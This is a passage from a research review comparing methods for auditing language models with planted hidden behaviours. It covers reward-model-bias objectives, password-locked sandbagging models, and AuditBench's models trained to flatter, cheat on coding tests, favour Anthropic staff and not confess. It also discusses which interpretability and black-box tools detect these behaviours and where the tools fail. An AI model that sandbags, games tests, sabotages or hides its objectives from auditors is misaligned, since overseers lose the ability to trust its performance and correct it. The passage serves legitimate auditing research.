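The success without training data is the strongest result for natural language explanations in any of these audits, but it depended on some favourable choices. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network because earlier work on this model had found a reward-model-bias feature there, but an analyst with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the researchers trained the system on a layer two thirds of the way through, the explanations mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

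The verbalizer began as a copy of the planted model, so it had already learned about reward-model bias and could have produced the phrase from memory instead of reading it from the activation. The clue may be useful to an auditor either way, but it shows what the activation contained only if the verbalizer read it there. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku model would help distinguish the two possibilities.

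The scoring also involved judgement. The researchers extended the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because the old rules favoured evidence from training data. This seems reasonable, but it means the results aren't comparable with the earlier 13% and 42%. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public replication of the planted model, so other groups can now run their own versions.

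### Features in models that hid their abilities

A model is sandbagging when it hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging models. The second team didn't use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging, the researchers checked whether features would have helped. They used a public dictionary made for Llama 3.3 70B, from which both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were derived.

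Some of the most active features looked suspicious. They concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, and appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama. Llama's top features had more to do with the task, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning. But Oak's list also included features for its distractor behaviours, harmless habits that the first team had added to confuse the auditors. Taylor and colleagues say the suspicious features could be weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors or holding back.

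The researchers looked more closely at a feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect. Its activity rose more from ordinary chat to the tests in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password. However, the feature wasn't among the most active, so an analyst reading from the top of the list would have missed it. The difference on the tests also appeared only after the researchers corrected for the feature's activity in Cedar on ordinary chat, which was unusually low by about one unit. Even then, the feature's activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed on each test.

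The original Llama, which wasn't sandbagging, would also have looked suspicious. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled as the assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. That feature wasn't among its top 20 on ordinary chat. An auditor who found this in a suspect model could easily have taken it as a sign that the model was withholding its abilities.

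Taylor and colleagues are still divided on whether features would have helped the auditors. They ranked features by activity and didn't ablate or steer any, so the results don't show whether the suspicious features caused the poor performance. They suggest ablation and steering as a next step.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much larger in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. Every combination of behaviour and methods gave a separate model, for a total of 56.

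An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every investigation. It submitted ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. White-box tools, which include feature dictionaries and activation oracles, use the model's internals, while black-box tools use only prompts and outputs. The table gives average success rates over all 56 models.

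| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without chat formatting, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated openings | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic generation | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box, and they worked only when a second language model generated a varied set of prompts. Without this help, the agent often ignored text completion or chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because it led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

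White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents and trained not to confess by the weaker of the two methods. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

#### When features helped

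Autoencoder features clearly helped in one case. The model had learned from documents to criticise AI regulation, and an agent that could only chat with it identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With features, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had used this model and 11 others while developing their tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how well the tools work.

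In another case, the agent didn't understand the relevant features. A model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. Its features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. In a shorter account of the work, they add that feature lists are long and that an agent has to decide which entries matter without knowing what to look for.

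The way the researchers chose features probably contributed to the poor results. They ran each model on 50 generic prompts, took the 50 most active features at every token, and kept only the positions where those features shared a theme. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not show up on such prompts. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. But when made to write user messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

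The tool also ranked features by activity rather than attribution, and its dictionary came from the original Llama, before the researchers planted anything. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a list of active features, but much weaker evidence about attribution rankings or graphs, which it didn't test.

### Do planted causes resemble natural ones?

Most of these models acquired their behaviours through a short, narrow round of extra training, which may make those behaviours unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A harmful tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be much more diffuse. In the hidden-objective audit, an analyst could also search for the documents about reward-model bias that caused the behaviour, but an objective that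 arose naturally may have no such documents behind it.

A planted cause can also be harder to find than a natural one. The sandbagging models learned directly when to underperform, so they never had to write out reasoning that an auditor could have read. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their models may have no real concept of themselves as sandbagging. Cedar learned to imitate a weaker model, which it could do without representing any intention to deceive. If the models lacked that concept, there may have been no clear sandbagging feature for a dictionary to learn, and the weak result is little evidence about a model that underperforms as part of a plan.

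How a behavior is planted greatly affects how often audits find it. In AuditBench, audits of models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools, compared with 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Several tools would have looked far more useful if the evaluation had used only the easier group. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a problem that wasn't planted.

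In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) search for unexpected behaviour that already occurs in language models, instead of planting it, and edit the prompts to find out what changes it. The outcome of each edit is the known answer, and tools for reading activations did not help agents predict it. This design removes the doubt about artificial training, but it tests a different skill. A careful reader of the transcript may guess a cause that is in the prompt, whereas a hidden objective may not be visible in the transcript at all.

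### Counting false alarms and time

Success rates mean little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and an audit catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 108 models, of which only 9, or about 8%, have a real problem. (These numbers are invented.)

Of the large audits here, only the sandbagging game had rules that penalised false alarms. Three of the five models in its final round were benign. To win, the auditors had to assign at least 90% confidence to every sandbagger and at most 50% to any benign model. In the first phase they flagged all three benign models, largely because of the distractor behaviours.

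AuditBench has no benign models, and its agents can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so an agent might sometimes succeed by guessing a common fault such as flattery. The scoring can also be too strict, because an agent that finds a real flaw in the original Llama gets no credit.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and two benign models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flags 30% of benign models would clear both about half the time.

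The analyst's effort is hard to compare across these audits. For SHIFT, the natural measure is the 67 features that a person had to read. In the final sandbagging game, the auditors had 160 person-hours and then another 80, or 48 per model, not counting the time they spent preparing their methods before they received the models. Each AuditBench agent could write 25,000 tokens. Tool output didn't count toward that limit, so an agent could receive a long feature list without using any of its budget. The computation needed to train the dictionary didn't count either.

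Bricken and colleagues built another agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.
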